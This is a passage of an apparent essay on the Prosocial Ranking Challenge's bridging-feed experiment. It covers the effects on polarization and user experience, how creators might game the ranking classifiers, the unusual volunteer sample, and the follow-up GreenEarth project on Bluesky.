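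The argument about phones applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If desktop browsing made up half of participants' use and both effects grew in proportion, polarization would fall by 0.054 standard deviations, but reported experience would fall by 0.076.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives several possible reasons for the worse experience. The team had no proper cycle of user testing, more news about the other side may be depressing, and some algorithms replaced posts that people valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. A platform could fix the lack of testing and perhaps the loss of valued posts, but the depressing news may come with reducing polarization in this way.

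Creators might also exploit flaws in the classifiers. Before the experiment, the team dropped one for nuance because it mostly rewarded long comments. Uprank Bridging's formula rewards personal stories and curiosity, so if it ran a whole platform, a page could gain reach by adding an invented personal story and a friendly question to every post. This would be adversarial Goodhart, and an experiment with a few thousand volunteers can't detect it because creators have no reason to tailor posts to so few feeds.

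The volunteers were unusual. Fewer than 4% of the more than 250,000 people who started the screening survey ended up in the final sample. Participants had to use Chrome and do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, and they received small payments for surveys. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, in January 2025, and by then they had used the new feeds for about three or four months, not six. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison is probably fair. But the results may not hold for people who scroll only on a phone.

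Members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people use and create such feeds on Bluesky and compatible apps. It could show whether people keep using a bridging feed when they are free to switch back, which the paid studies couldn't. It won't replace a randomized experiment, because people who choose a bridging feed will differ from those who don't.
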